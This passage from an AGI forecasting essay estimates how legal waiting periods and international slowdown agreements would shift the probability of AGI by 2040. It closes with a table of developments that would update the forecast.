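The proposed legal wait could delay AGI by longer. Suppose a developer produces a better research model every six months and all work on capabilities stops for 60 to 90 days each time. Progress would take between 1.33 and 1.5 times as long, and an AGI due at the end of 2033 would arrive between spring 2036 and mid-2037. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

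Some much more ambitious plans would still allow AGI before 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe Kokotajlo's proposal for an internationally agreed slowdown, under which only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI that could replace that many workers would almost certainly meet the definition of AGI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits might not take effect before AGI either, because AGI only has to match the median professional.

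A slowdown that lasts beyond 2040 would take far more. Fudan University describes a proposal for a pause that would apply only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify each other's compliance, because a company that stopped alone would mostly fall behind. An agreement would have to cover research as well as the size of training runs, because if governments froze training compute but algorithms still became just 1.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 200-fold in 13 years. The agreement would also have to survive several changes of government in each country.

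In 2026, US President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express. But Lotz reports that pressure for new restrictions is building in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. A serious AI accident could change the politics quickly.

One way to add all this to the forecast is to give an 80% chance to delays of about six months, 15% to delays of about three years, and 5% to an agreement that holds until close to 2040 or beyond. If AGI still has a 10% chance under that agreement, perhaps because someone breaks it, then

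0.80 × 73% + 0.15 × 65% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 69%

The slowdown branch lowers the forecast by about five percentage points, and more than half of that comes from the least likely outcome. The true effect of the shorter delays may be even smaller, because governments are most likely to intervene if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, when AGI would otherwise arrive early. A three-year delay from 2029 to 2032 would not change whether AGI arrives by 2040, although it would matter a great deal for a 2030 forecast.

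### What to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which specific developments would prompt a reassessment. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Deciding beforehand how much each result would change the forecast makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

In the earlier example of fifty AI-run shops, success raises p from 65% to about 87% and failure lowers it to about 41%. With S and A unchanged, the 2040 forecast becomes 81% after success or 67% after failure. Even a very informative test of the current approach moves this forecast by less than ten points either way, so evidence about S and A deserves at least as much attention.

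| Observation | Input it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run shops do as well as similar human-run ones by the end of 2028 | p | Up; down if they clearly fail |
| Published experiments show that training on maths and code improves messy work | p and S | Up if the transfer is strong, down if it is weak |
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help | S | Up |
| Time horizons outside software start to catch up with those in software | S | Up; down if the gap widens |
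| The doubling time for software horizons stays above nine months while compute still grows quickly | S | Down |
| AI leads more than half of a major developer's research, by an outside count | S and A | Up, especially for 2030 |
| The pace of progress keeps rising without faster growth in compute or staff | S and A | Up |
| Large developers cut their capital spending before 2030 | S, and A by less | Down |
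| War or a blockade stops chip production in Taiwan | S and A | Down |
| A different method matches leading language models at paid work with similar compute | A | Up |
| World models stop improving with compute, even with new data and training methods | A | Down |
| Anthropic extends its delay, or Congress requires a wait of 60 to 90 days | Slowdown of months | Slightly down |
| The United States and China agree to limit both training and research, with verification | Slowdown past 2040 | Sharply down |
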